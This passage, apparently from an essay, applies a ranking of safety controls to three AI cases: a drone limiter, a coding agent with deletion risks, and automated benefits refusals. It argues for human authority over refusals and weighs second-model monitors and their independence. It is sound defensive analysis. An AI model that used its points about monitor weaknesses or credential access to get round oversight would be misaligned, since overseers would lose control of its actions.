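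This answer depends on what counts as the hazard. Elimination means withholding the system's power to refuse people if that power is the hazard, but removing the officials if the hazard is their inconsistency. Kulveit and colleagues foresee governments coming to regard human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk, and a manager with that view could cite the same ranking to justify removing officials. Organisations also rarely start with elimination, as the hospital figures showed, and a firm that withholds powers from its AI systems may lose business to one that does not.

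Even a careful user of the hierarchy could miss a gradual loss of human authority, because the ranking compares remedies for one hazard at a time and none of those hazards includes lost authority. An office could treat that loss as a hazard in its own right. Before adopting each remedy, it could write down who will still be able to refuse or reverse a decision. Once a year, it could also run for a day without the system and count how many claims its officials can decide.

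### The three cases

| Premise | Drone | Coding agent | Benefits refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and safe state known in advance | Mostly | For the worst harms | Only in part |
| Safeguard simpler and independent | Yes, with its own sensors | Yes for permissions, doubtful for a second model | Doubtful when both read the same file |
| Hazard does not adapt | Yes, without an attacker | No | No |
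| Person only a barrier | In flight | For most commands | No |

The ranking applies to the drone almost unchanged. The limiter should act without human approval, because requiring a pilot to approve each turn would mostly add delay. People still decide where the drone may fly, test the limiter, and choose a safe state for each site. They also need a way to land the drone when something the envelope does not cover enters the scene.

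The coding agent needs controls from the top of the ranking more than from the middle. The company should keep production credentials away from the agent, store backups where those credentials cannot delete them, and have the cloud provider delay deletions. A second model can screen the remaining commands, since it is likely to do better than a person answering hundreds of prompts. The person's attention is more useful at the few points where a change reaches customers, provided they have time to examine the change and can reject it without having to explain a missed deadline.

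The ranking is a poor guide to who should decide whether to refuse benefits. Devices can help, for example by checking the arithmetic, flagging missing documents and blocking refusal letters that give no reasons. But the refusal itself should come from an official who has heard the claimant, has the authority to depart from the recommendation and can report when a rule produces absurd results. Officials will make mistakes, including some that a program would not. The office should measure those mistakes and use devices to catch them, but a program's lower error rate would not by itself justify taking the decision away from a person who can answer for it.
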